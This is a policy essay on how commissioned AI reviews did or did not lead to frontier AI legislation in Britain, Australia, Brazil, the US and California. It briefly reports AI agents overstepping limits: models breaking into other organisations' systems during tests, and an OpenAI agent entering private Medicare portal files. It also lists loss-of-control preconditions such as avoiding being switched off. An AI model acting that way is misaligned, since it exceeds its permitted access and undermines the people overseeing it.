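The commission produced a main paper on capabilities and risks, the GO-Science annex on future risks, a second annex on generative AI up to 2025, and a set of scenarios for 2030.

The main paper summarises published research, which is the best way to learn what scientists have already measured. Some of those measurements would help anyone drafting a law. UK government officials report that the computing power used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade, or roughly sixfold a year. Meanwhile, better algorithms had roughly halved the compute needed for a given performance each year. If a model takes $C_0$ operations to train today, a developer could match it $t$ years later with

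$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{2^t}$$

Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the best model of the day took 1.6 × 10^26. At that rate, a developer could match it three years later with 2 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover the new model. A drafter could therefore have learned from the 2023 paper that a compute threshold needs regular revision. The officials also warn that people can cheaply improve a model after its initial training, with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning data. A law that required only one round of tests before release would miss those improvements.

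A literature summary is less helpful where nobody has measured anything. Legislators would want to know which new abilities a model will gain from more compute, but the officials admit that researchers cannot reliably predict this.

GO-Science consulted experts partly to fill such gaps. Consultation can show how far experts disagree, but not who is right. Their estimates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, so a legislator can conclude only that a law should not depend on any one date. GO-Science officials also found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could threaten human existence, though many experts thought this highly unlikely. Failing to rule out a danger is a weak finding, because the same is true of most poorly understood dangers. The officials' list of what would have to happen is more helpful: a system would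 need to outpace safety measures, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. A law could require developers to test for each of these.

The annex on generative AI resembles an intelligence assessment, and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, credited it to the UK's intelligence community. The annex says that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing threats than to create wholly new ones, and that the need for physical supplies would almost certainly remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks. On the standard scale that British intelligence analysts use, "almost certain" means a probability of at least 95%. A forecast with a date and a probability is useful to legislators because someone can check it afterwards. But legislators can't inspect secret sources, and a forecast that ends in 2025 covers little of the time that any statute is in force.

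The scenarios describe five versions of 2030, including one in which advanced AI is unpredictable, a "Wild West" in which many people misuse widely available tools, and one in which AI disappoints. GO-Science varied factors such as who owns the technology, how safe it is and how well countries cooperate. Because the scenarios have no probabilities attached, legislators can't use them to predict the future, but they can check whether a proposed law would work in several of them. A licence for training the largest models might be valuable if a few companies were building unpredictable systems. It would do much less in the Wild West, and if AI disappointed, it would mostly be a burden. A duty to report serious incidents would still produce information if the danger materialised, and would be less of a burden than a licence if it didn't.

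That exercise needs a proposal to test, and the government had no frontier AI bill in October 2023. The government summarised the scenarios in the GO-Science annex for the summit but did not add the full report to the collection until April 2025.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed the Bletchley Declaration at the summit on 1 November 2023. Much of the declaration resembles the British papers.

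| Subject | British papers | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day | Almost the same words, plus narrow AI that could cause harm |
| Misuse | Dual-use science, cyberattacks and disinformation | Intentional misuse, with special concern about biotechnology, cybersecurity and disinformation |
| Loss of control | People hand over control, or AI systems reduce it | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
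| Social harms | A major category, including bias and disruption to jobs | Fairness, bias and privacy appear, but outside the passage on frontier risks |
| Worst case | An existential threat that the evidence cannot rule out | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Response | More research | Shared scientific understanding, and policies that may differ by country |

The resemblance is weak evidence that the papers persuaded anyone. British officials were preparing the summit and the papers at the same time, and had published their definition of frontier AI a month earlier. Diplomats usually settle most of a summit text before the leaders arrive, so a paper published a week beforehand could hardly have changed their minds. More likely, the same officials influenced both documents.

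The declaration differs from the British paper in ways that may reflect other governments' views. It covers some narrow AI, which the paper had excluded. It also mentions national policies, including tests and greater transparency from developers, but it lets each country decide how to adopt them and does not require any signatory to pass a law.

### A research institute instead of a regulator

In a speech the day after the papers came out, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models and proposed an international panel of experts, which led to the report that Bengio chaired. He also argued against rushing to regulate, partly because it is hard to write sensible laws for something that nobody fully understands yet. The papers supported that position by showing how much was unknown.

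In its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, the government claimed that the papers had "laid the groundwork" for international agreement. This is fair if it means that they gave delegates a common vocabulary. The government also accepted that every country would eventually need to legislate, once understanding of the risks had matured. It set no date for legislation and named no measurable finding that would trigger a bill, so ministers could always decide that it was too early.

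The institute has lasted, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. The Associated Press reports in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that the institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. But AISI is not a regulator, and it can test companies' models only if they agree.

### The promised bill

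Before the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After winning, it made a more cautious commitment in its first King's Speech, which sets out a British government's legislative plans. The government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers. *The upcoming King's Speech*, a Computer Weekly opinion article by a campaigner for AI legislation, reports that a draft bill due at the end of 2024 did not appear, and neither did a consultation that ministers had signalled in late 2025.

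The King's Speech of May 2026 included no AI bill (Mondaq, *King's Speech 2026*, 2026). The closest measure was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI products under controlled conditions where existing rules slow them down. Less than two years earlier, the government had been planning requirements for AI developers.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. His government disbanded the science department that had published the 2023 paper, which led to an urgent question in the House of Lords about funding and strategy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*).

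Pressure for a law grew after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in response to the "scale and seriousness" of the threat to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

That month a Labour backbencher, Alex Sobel, did introduce a bill on frontier AI. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the non-profit ControlAI drafted it. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around human authorities. A regulator could be sure that a system met this definition only after the system had shown that it could defeat the authorities, which would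 be too late. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources someone could use to build such a system. In practice, the bill's effect would depend almost entirely on what counted as a precursor.

Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support, and this bill had none. Mondaq expected it to make little progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

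### What ministers said in the autumn of 2026

In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee on 23 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). He was more dismissive at the Labour conference soon afterwards. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he argued Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the necessary data centres and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

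The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thought that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, but this is not a ban, and a developer with licensed data can train freely. Copyright law also does little about training abroad. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that any took place in the UK. Even if the minister were right about British developers, people in Britain would still use models that American and Chinese companies trained elsewhere.

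By mid-October Narayan was promising to legislate wherever necessary. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that he had offered no new power, timetable or duty on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*).

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee set out what a law might contain in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. For example, nobody has a statutory right to examine a model before release, and no public body can halt a dangerous one. The list also includes independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which the Californian scholars had also covered. The 2023 paper had established that frontier AI might be dangerous, and the committee was asking who should have the power to respond.

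Burnham responded to part of this on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) listed four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and confidence that AI serves good purposes. Burnham hoped to agree them internationally in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI and promised to pass a cyber security bill that would make essential services, data centres and IT providers report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would mostly place duties on the victims of an attack rather than on the developers of the AI used in it.

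The next day, Khan (2026) reported in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that the government was still refusing to commit to new AI laws.

### Why research did not lead to rules

The 2023 paper concluded that more research was necessary, and the government then paid for more research. This explains Sunak's policy well, but not why Labour promised binding rules nine months later on much the same evidence, or why it then failed to introduce them.

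A lack of evidence does not easily explain the position in 2026 either. GO-Science had warned in 2023 that dangerous capabilities might outpace safety measures if they developed quickly or unexpectedly. AISI wrote in a letter that Burnham read out to MPs that it now believed this could happen "on the current course", though it remained highly uncertain (reproduced in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute added that nobody had reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Sunak had wanted an institute that could tell ministers about the risks, and when AISI did so, the government responded with principles.

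The paper may still have contributed to the delay by not listing options for legislation. Wiener could take whole sentences from the California report and turn several of its recommendations into duties, while British drafters had to work out whom to regulate and how. But a department with two years to prepare could have done that work, or commissioned a second review on which rules are effective.

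Changes of government explain even less. The change in July 2024 made a law more likely, because the party that had promised one took office. Starmer's government then had a large majority for two years, missed its own date for a draft, and omitted the bill from the King's Speech two months before Burnham arrived. Turnover probably slowed progress towards a law after that. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the *Financial Times* describing AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office.

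Competitiveness and American policy are the explanations that best fit the period from early 2025 to mid-2026. In February 2025 *The Guardian*, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The emphasis on growth in the 2026 King's Speech is consistent with this. But the evidence is thin and consists largely of anonymous briefing and timing. The draft was also due before Trump took office, though after he had won the election.

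The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee draws on OECD estimates to suggest that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Its members use the figure to argue for regulation, because they expect people and businesses to adopt AI only if they trust it. They also think Britain could export its expertise in testing. If they are right, ministers who delayed a law to protect growth may have held growth back. However, the estimates don't measure how much any particular law would change adoption.

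By November 2026 Burnham was openly calling for international guardrails that Trump had dismissed as unnecessary, and he still had no bill, so deference to Washington cannot be the whole explanation either. One reason may be that most leading developers are abroad. A British law could apply to any company that sells its models in the UK, much as the EU's does, but a company might respond by releasing its best models late in Britain or not at all. It might also stop giving AISI early access.

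Voluntary access also has drawbacks. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people at the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him they were also worried about the lack of guardrails. Burnham wants the G20's leaders to sign his compact in November 2027, four years after Bletchley, but he conceded to the MPs that the world could not wait that long to act.

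## Commissioned reviews in Australia, Brazil and the US federal government

British officials reviewed the research on frontier AI without proposing rules, but other governments divided the work differently. Australia's government asked academics two factual questions and left the policy options to its own officials. The US Commerce Department had to review the evidence and recommend a policy. Brazil's Senate went furthest by asking a commission of jurists to write the law as well.

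### Australia's two questions

Early in 2023 the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the Australian government, asked the country's learned academies for a quick report on generative AI. Bell, Burgess and colleagues delivered the *Generative AI Rapid Research Information Report* (2023) that March. They had to answer two questions. The first was what opportunities and risks large language models and similar systems would bring over the next two, five and ten years, and the second was what strategies other advanced economies had adopted since ChatGPT launched at the end of November 2022. The second question therefore covered only about four months of policy.

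The review acknowledged limits to its answer to the first question and, in effect, left part of that ten-year question unanswered. iTnews' *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation* quotes the review as finding it "almost impossible to accurately forecast opportunities over the next decade", given the speed of innovation, the amount of investment and the lack of technical information. The review considered the known risks clearer, but some emerging kinds hard to forecast.

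Neither question was about whether Australia needed new rules. The government addressed that in a separate discussion paper, which the law firm HSF Kramer (2023) describes as informed by the academics' report. Science minister Husic announced both documents together in *Safe and responsible AI*, and the academies welcomed them in ATSE's *Learned Academies deliver Rapid Response Information Report on Generative AI* (2023). Readers could therefore compare the evidence with the government's options from the first day of the consultation, which ran from 1 June to 4 August 2023.

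### The guardrails that Australia shelved

In its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response*, the Australian Government promised an expert body to help develop options for "guardrails", meaning duties on those who build or use AI. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, published in September 2024, about 18 months after the rapid report, proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The government argued that its consultations had shown the existing system to be "not fit for purpose".

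They based that claim on the consultations rather than on the academics' report. Consultation replies are fairly weak evidence for it, but the report could not have provided better evidence, because nobody had asked the academics whether Australian law was adequate.

The government abandoned the approach in December 2025. *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (MLex, 2025) reports that ministers said established laws would remain the "foundation" for dealing with AI's risks, and that they set aside A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute. In *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, Johnson (2025) reported that the government had paused ten guardrails and judged that the government had given business what it wanted.

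The reversal seems to have had more to do with priorities than with research. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that the new plan was meant to improve Australia's reputation as a place to invest in AI. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision "a major reversal" but accepted that avoiding big legal changes made sense given the plan's main goal. Parker and Weatherall had both contributed to the 2023 report.

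### A second rapid review in 2026

Australia changed course again within a year. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for information on public health spending got into private files on a Medicare statistics portal. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI said it learned of this in August and found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company told the government in September through a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

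In late September the Australian government set up a task force to look for gaps in the law on reporting, enforcement and cyber defence, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. On 10 November ministers released 18 recommendations from what they called a rapid review by federal agencies, and accepted all of them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* mentions one possible new offence, "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it.

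The government now plans an AI safety regulator. Under the proposals, reported in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, frontier AI companies would have to manage serious risks, keep their models secure, allow independent evaluation and quickly disclose incidents. The plan partly revives what the government shelved the previous December, since the 2024 proposals would also have placed duties on developers, including those of advanced general-purpose models.

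*AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, announced a set of national AI standards before ministers learned of the breach. The review therefore added to a law they were already planning. The breach probably did more than the review to make the safety duties compulsory. It showed that a company could wait weeks before telling a government about a break-in, and no forecast was needed to see that a reporting deadline would help. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they would welcome compulsory reporting, so this part of the plan had little opposition from the companies it would cover.

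The evidence behind the other recommendations is harder to judge because the government has not published the full review. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, suggested national security was the reason. That may justify withholding details of weak systems, but it does not obviously justify withholding the argument for a new criminal offence. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the review showed the agencies overseeing cybersecurity were among the best in the world. Federal agencies wrote the review, so the government was assessing its own work, and outsiders cannot check the result.

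The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would carry out the independent tests and how anyone would know the testers were capable. California's legislators had the same worry about auditors. The Australian government also seems to have delayed the bill. In September it intended to introduce the bill before the end of 2026, but by November ČT24 was reporting that parliament would receive it in 2027.

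### The US report on open weights

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report within 270 days on powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, handled the work. In its February 2024 request for public comment, NTIA (2024) repeated the order's wording, which covered potential risks, benefits, other implications, and "appropriate policy and regulatory approaches". This question was more balanced than the one British officials had set themselves, because NTIA could recommend strict rules, light ones or none.

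NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) on 30 July 2024, 274 days after the order. As the law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains, the report used a "marginal risk analysis" that looked only at the risks specific to open weights.

Their baseline therefore differed from the California report's, which compared AI with earlier technology such as a search engine. Suppose 100 frauds a year succeed when criminals have only a search engine, 130 when they can also use a company's closed chatbot, and 135 when they can download an equivalent model. Compared with the search engine, AI adds 35 frauds, but opening the weights adds only five. If better chatbots later raise the last two figures to 200 and 205, the marginal risk of openness is still five, although total fraud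 has risen by about half. The test suits the question Biden asked, but its result is not evidence that frontier AI as a whole needs no rules.

NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict the availability of open weights at that time. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, summarised the reason as "insufficient evidence to justify restrictions". The agency did not claim to have shown that open models were safe. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA officials as calling it "extremely difficult" to quantify the marginal risks and benefits, and admitting that they offer "relatively little insight" into future models.

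The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the US government to monitor dual-use foundation models with widely available weights in three stages. The government should first collect evidence, for example by supporting research and encouraging transparency, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted NTIA Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It should then evaluate that evidence and, if necessary, act on it. Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists restrictions on access among the possible actions.

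One item to monitor was the lag between a new ability's appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open one. This matters because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. If the lag is $\ell$ months, testing a new ability takes $t$ months and making a rule takes $r$ months, the government can act in time only if

$$\ell > t + r$$

With a hypothetical lag of 12 months, an agency that needs four months to test and six to make a rule would finish two months before the download. With a lag of eight months, it would finish two months after. Monitoring is therefore a sound plan only if the government can act quickly. NTIA recommended that the government develop benchmarks for when to act, but did not set any itself.

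President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than six months after the report. The report had already fulfilled its part of the order, and NTIA still had its fact sheet online in June 2026 (NTIA, 2024). The order had required only a report, so even before the repeal the government had no obligation to follow the report's advice. After the repeal, the government could still follow the advice against restrictions by doing nothing. The monitoring was more vulnerable because it needed staff, money and an administration that wanted the results.

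### Brazil's jurists write a bill

By 2022 Brazil's Senate was considering several AI bills, including one that the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had already passed. The Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed 18 jurists to help write a single text to replace them. The jurists held hearings, took written evidence and produced a report with a complete draft law. The newsletter RedeGN described the draft as strongly inspired by the European Union's proposed AI Act, which also sorts systems by risk. Pacheco then introduced the draft under his own name as Bill 2338/2023.

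| Date | Progress of the jurists' draft |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The jurists deliver it |
| May 2023 | Pacheco introduces it in the Senate |
| August 2023 | The Senate creates a temporary committee to examine it with related bills |
| 5 December 2024 | The committee approves a revised version |
| 10 December 2024 | The full Senate approves the bill |
| 17 March 2025 | The Chamber of Deputies records its receipt |
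| 9 June 2026 | The Chamber's president postpones a vote |
| 5 November 2026 | The Chamber has no committee opinion and no date for a vote |

The Senate created the committee to examine the bills connected with the jurists' final report, according to the committee's rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. The committee took a year longer than planned to vote, Congresso em Foco reports. An earlier attempt failed, and Brasil de Fato attributes this to lobbying by technology companies and the national industry confederation, and to resistance from right-wing senators.

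Senators received almost 200 amendments before the committee's vote, according to Brasil de Fato (2024), and more on the day of the final debate. The official record, Senado Federal, lists the committee's version as amendment 199, a complete replacement for Pacheco's text. The replacement kept the jurists' basic method of imposing stricter duties on riskier systems. In Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), campaigners supported the late November version of this text for that reason, but complained that it had weakened workers' rights and the protection from automation promised in Brazil's constitution.

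The Senate also expanded the rules on copyright. Pacheco's bill had mainly exempted some data mining by bodies such as research institutions and libraries. The version that went to the Chamber requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used and to pay the owners, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The jurists gathered their evidence in 2022, so they could hardly have covered the dispute over training generative models that followed ChatGPT's release.

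The bill's risk categories, its central idea, are now in doubt. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy preparing the Chamber's version, said in May 2026 that he would remove them from the text and let regulators classify systems by risk. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*, he argues that a system may be high-risk today and safe tomorrow. This is a good argument for letting regulators revise the list, which the jurists' draft already allowed, but a weaker one for having no list. Without a list, the developer of a medical diagnosis tool would not know from the law which duties to prepare for.

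Ribeiro had hoped to finish by the end of 2025. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, then expected a text on 9 June 2026 but postponed the vote that day to seek an agreement with the Senate. He had reason to negotiate, because any change by the Chamber sends the bill back to the senators. Most of the law would take effect only 730 days after publication, so even if Congress had finished in December 2026, most duties would have started six years after the jurists delivered their draft.

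### Should the reviewers draft the law?

Brazil is the only one of the three countries where the reviewers also drafted legislation, so the comparison can suggest what difference drafting makes but not prove it. Drafting helped at the start. Brazil had a complete bill five months after its jurists finished, whereas Australian officials took 18 months to turn a general report into proposed duties. Drafting a clause also means deciding whether "high-risk" includes recruitment software, which a report can leave vague, so critics have a specific rule to argue about. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), a detailed commentary by a coalition of digital rights groups, appeared three months after the bill.

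The main drawback of a drafting commission is that it can hardly conclude that no law is needed. NTIA looked at the evidence and advised against restrictions. Brazil's jurists were asked to help write a replacement text, so they had to produce one whatever they heard at their hearings. Reviewers who have written a clause also have a reason to defend it and to give less weight to evidence against it.

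A draft law can also go out of date faster than a review. The jurists finished their draft within days of ChatGPT's release. A review completed that month would also have missed later developments, but its readers could have treated it as background and asked for an update. The senators had to amend the draft clause by clause while industry lobbied them over each change.

Having reviewers draft a law probably doesn't make it more likely to pass. The Californian scholars wrote no clauses, yet Newsom signed SB 53 just over three months after their final report. A powerful sponsor seems to matter more. Pacheco appointed the jurists, introduced their bill and proposed the committee that examined it, and the bill passed the chamber he led. It then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, whose members had passed their own AI bill before the jurists started work. In Australia, Husic was no longer the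 minister responsible when the government shelved the guardrails he had championed.

On balance, it is better to keep the two jobs separate, at least at first. A government could ask reviewers whether a new rule is justified and leave them free to answer no. If they answer yes, it could ask them who the rule should cover, what it should require and who should check compliance, then let professional drafters write the clauses. The extra stage would probably have added little time in Brazil. Its jurists took about nine months, while the bill spent 16 months with the Senate's committee and had been in the Chamber for almost 20 months by November 2026.

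## How to tell whether a report changed a law

Newsom signed SB 53 about three months after his experts published their final report, and the law repeats several of their sentences. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the law as drawing extensively on their recommendations. But the report changed the law only if California would otherwise have had a different law or none, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The evidence has to be indirect, and some kinds are much better than others.

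### Why citation proves little

Politicians cite research that helps them. Wiener had good reason to credit the governor's own experts whether or not they had changed his mind, because he needed the governor's signature and the governor had vetoed Wiener's previous bill for lacking an empirical basis. A study in *Science* of 25 years of US policy documents found very little overlap between the research that Democrats and Republicans cite in congressional committees and think tanks, according to The Journalist's Resource. If both sides simply followed the evidence, they would probably cite more of the same work.

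A report can also influence legislation without being cited. A legislative aide may learn from it how to think about a problem and never mention the report.

The sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished several ways of using research, and the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) groups them into three. In *instrumental* use, officials apply research directly to a decision, such as adopting a reporting rule because a study recommends it. In *conceptual* use, research changes how they see a problem, as when a legislator stops asking which models to ban and starts asking what companies should disclose. *Tactical* use is strategic or symbolic, and includes quoting a report to defend a bill already written.

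Weiss thought that conceptual use was common and direct use rare. In a 1977 article, she argued that officials turn to research mainly to understand a problem and less often to find a solution. According to AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, she called it "wildly optimistic" to expect commissioned studies to settle decisions. For that to happen, officials with clear authority must face a well-defined choice that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear, well supported and on time, and must not threaten strong political interests.

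California met some of these conditions. The legislature had the authority to act, and the final report arrived while SB 53 was before the Assembly. But the evidence on catastrophic risk was far from clear, and the law omits outside audits, which would have burdened powerful companies. Weiss also observed that research has a better chance when it has "ready-made partisans who will fight for its implementation". Wiener was one, which made the report more likely to affect the law but also makes its effect harder to separate from his.

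### Timing

The simplest test is to compare what a bill contained before the report came out with what its sponsor added afterwards. The public computing cluster and the basic whistleblower protections fail this test because Wiener had proposed both in 2024. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents pass it because he added them to SB 53 three weeks after the final report.

When a bill changes soon after a report is published, the report may have influenced it, but so may other events in the same weeks. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reports that the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. A state senator might well have waited for that vote before expanding his bill.

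The draft report came out in March with much the same emphasis on transparency. Wiener praised it but waited another 16 weeks to add safety disclosures to his bill. Since the draft would already have given him the ideas, the wait suggests that he wanted the authority of a final report, the end of the moratorium, or both. MultiState's suggestion that the final report "perhaps gave the green light" is about political permission rather than content.

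### Matching the text

Comparing wording can show what drafters copied. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) used this method to find the sources of the Affordable Care Act, the US health law of 2010. They collected 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills from the 2009–10 Congress and divided them into 119,704 sections, which gave 7.2 billion possible pairs of sections. They discarded pairs that shared too few ten-word sequences, which left about 1.6 million to compare in detail.

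For this they used the Smith–Waterman algorithm, a method originally designed for comparing genetic sequences. It looks for the best-matching stretch in two texts and tolerates small differences. If the stretch has $m$ matching characters, $u$ mismatched ones and gaps of lengths $k_1, k_2, \ldots$, its score is

$$S = 2m - u - \sum_i (5 + 0.5\,k_i)$$

Two of the researchers and an assistant judged 3,400 matches by hand to learn what score indicated a shared policy idea. After software had removed standard legal phrases, a cutoff of 1,046 captured 97% of the shared ideas, but only 65% of the matches above it were genuine. Most of the false matches were standard phrases that the software had missed, so the team improved it before the main analysis.

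Of the health law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched parts of 204 earlier bills. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of those bills, but the final vote alone would not show this overlap because every Republican in Congress opposed the law.

The method would be less helpful for SB 53. When the drafters borrowed the report's sentence about key instruments for transparency, they left out "third-party evaluations". That phrase and one adjacent space total 24 characters, so the gap lowers the score by 17 points, which nine matching characters elsewhere are enough to offset. The algorithm would treat the omission as trivial, although it removed the most contested idea in the sentence.

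Wilkerson and colleagues look for text that gives someone legal authority or a legal duty, so the copied findings would not count under their definition. Most single sentences would also be too short, since a score of 1,046 requires at least 523 matching characters, or roughly 80 words. The three criteria that California's technology department must consider when it reviews the law's thresholds also come from the report, and they are better evidence under this definition because they tell an agency what to do.

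Matching text does not show who copied whom. Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)* found that a 2015 Wisconsin bill restricting abortion matched a 2012 Louisiana bill almost perfectly. Louisiana could not have copied the later bill, but the drafters in both states could have used a third text. The same problem arises in California, where MultiState noticed that the principles in the draft report closely echoed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. Some of what SB 53 shares with the report may come from that bill.

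Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that text matching cannot establish causality. They suggest looking only at what changed after a bill's introduction and adding other evidence. For example, their software traced the health law's rule on breaks for nursing mothers to bills by Representative Carolyn Maloney and Senator Jeff Merkley, and Maloney's website confirmed the connection.

### Process tracing

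Political scientists use *process tracing* to compare explanations of a single event. They work out what each explanation predicts and look for evidence that only one of them predicts. Let $M$ be the claim that the report shaped the duties in SB 53, $N$ the claim that Wiener used it only to justify them, and $E$ a piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(N \mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(E \mid N)}$$

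Suppose the two claims start out equally likely, and the chance of seeing copied findings is 90% if the report shaped the duties ($M$) and 70% if it did not ($N$). Copied findings then raise the probability of $M$ from 50% to 56%. Now suppose someone finds an internal draft from early June with no disclosure duties, and a later draft in which an aide has written a page number from the report beside each new duty. If the chance of finding these drafts is 50% under $M$ and 5% under $N$, they raise the probability of $M$ from 50% to 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one internal document can be stronger evidence than many quotations from the report.

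The public evidence on whether the report changed SB 53 is mixed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection connects the experts' advice on combining mandatory and voluntary reporting with the rule that lets members of the public report incidents. That rule and the threshold criteria are both operative provisions that match specific advice in the report. The revenue test is evidence against influence, because its defenders cited the report but ignored its advice against tests of company size, which looks like tactical use.

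### Interviews

An interviewer can ask about drafts and conversations that left no public record. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, an interview study of health policy, reports that legislators valued non-partisan research but underused it because of how the legislature works. The proposed remedies include limiting the number of bills and guaranteeing time to read them. If time is that short, few of the legislators who voted for SB 53 are likely to have studied the report, so the people to interview are Wiener's staff, the groups that sponsored the bill, committee staff and the governor's advisers.

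A good interviewer would ask policymakers where each duty came from before mentioning the report. The interviewer would then ask which recommendations they rejected and why, and what they would have done if the experts had advised against a new law. People tend to remember their decisions as better informed than they were, so the answers need checking against dated drafts and emails.

Wiener's published statements are a weaker substitute. When the draft came out, he said that it "affirms with cutting edge research" the need to act and that it built on work the legislature had begun the year before. He sounds as if he had found support for a view he already held. In September, his office credited the report but also wrote that SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both could be true, since the experts may have helped persuade legislators that voluntary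 commitments were not enough. But legislators could have used the companies' existing practices as a model even without the report.

### Bills without a report

The closest comparison is SB 1047, which had the same sponsor and went to the same governor a year earlier. The legislature passed it without a commissioned report, so legislators evidently did not need one to approve strict rules. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed the later bill, but the two bills also had different provisions.

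The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions of SB 1047 that SB 53 left out. Besides the shutdown and pre-training duties, these included fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing, that fine could have reached $10 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Nobody knows how Newsom would have responded to a strict bill backed by the report, or to a mild bill without it.

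According to ZwillGen, New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature, required developers to publish safety protocols and disclose incidents within 72 hours, and a Michigan bill combined public protocols with audits and whistleblower protection. The Future of Privacy Forum says SB 1047 inspired New York's bill and mentions no commissioned report. This suggests that legislators could come up with the central duty in SB 53, publishing safety protocols, without a commissioned report.

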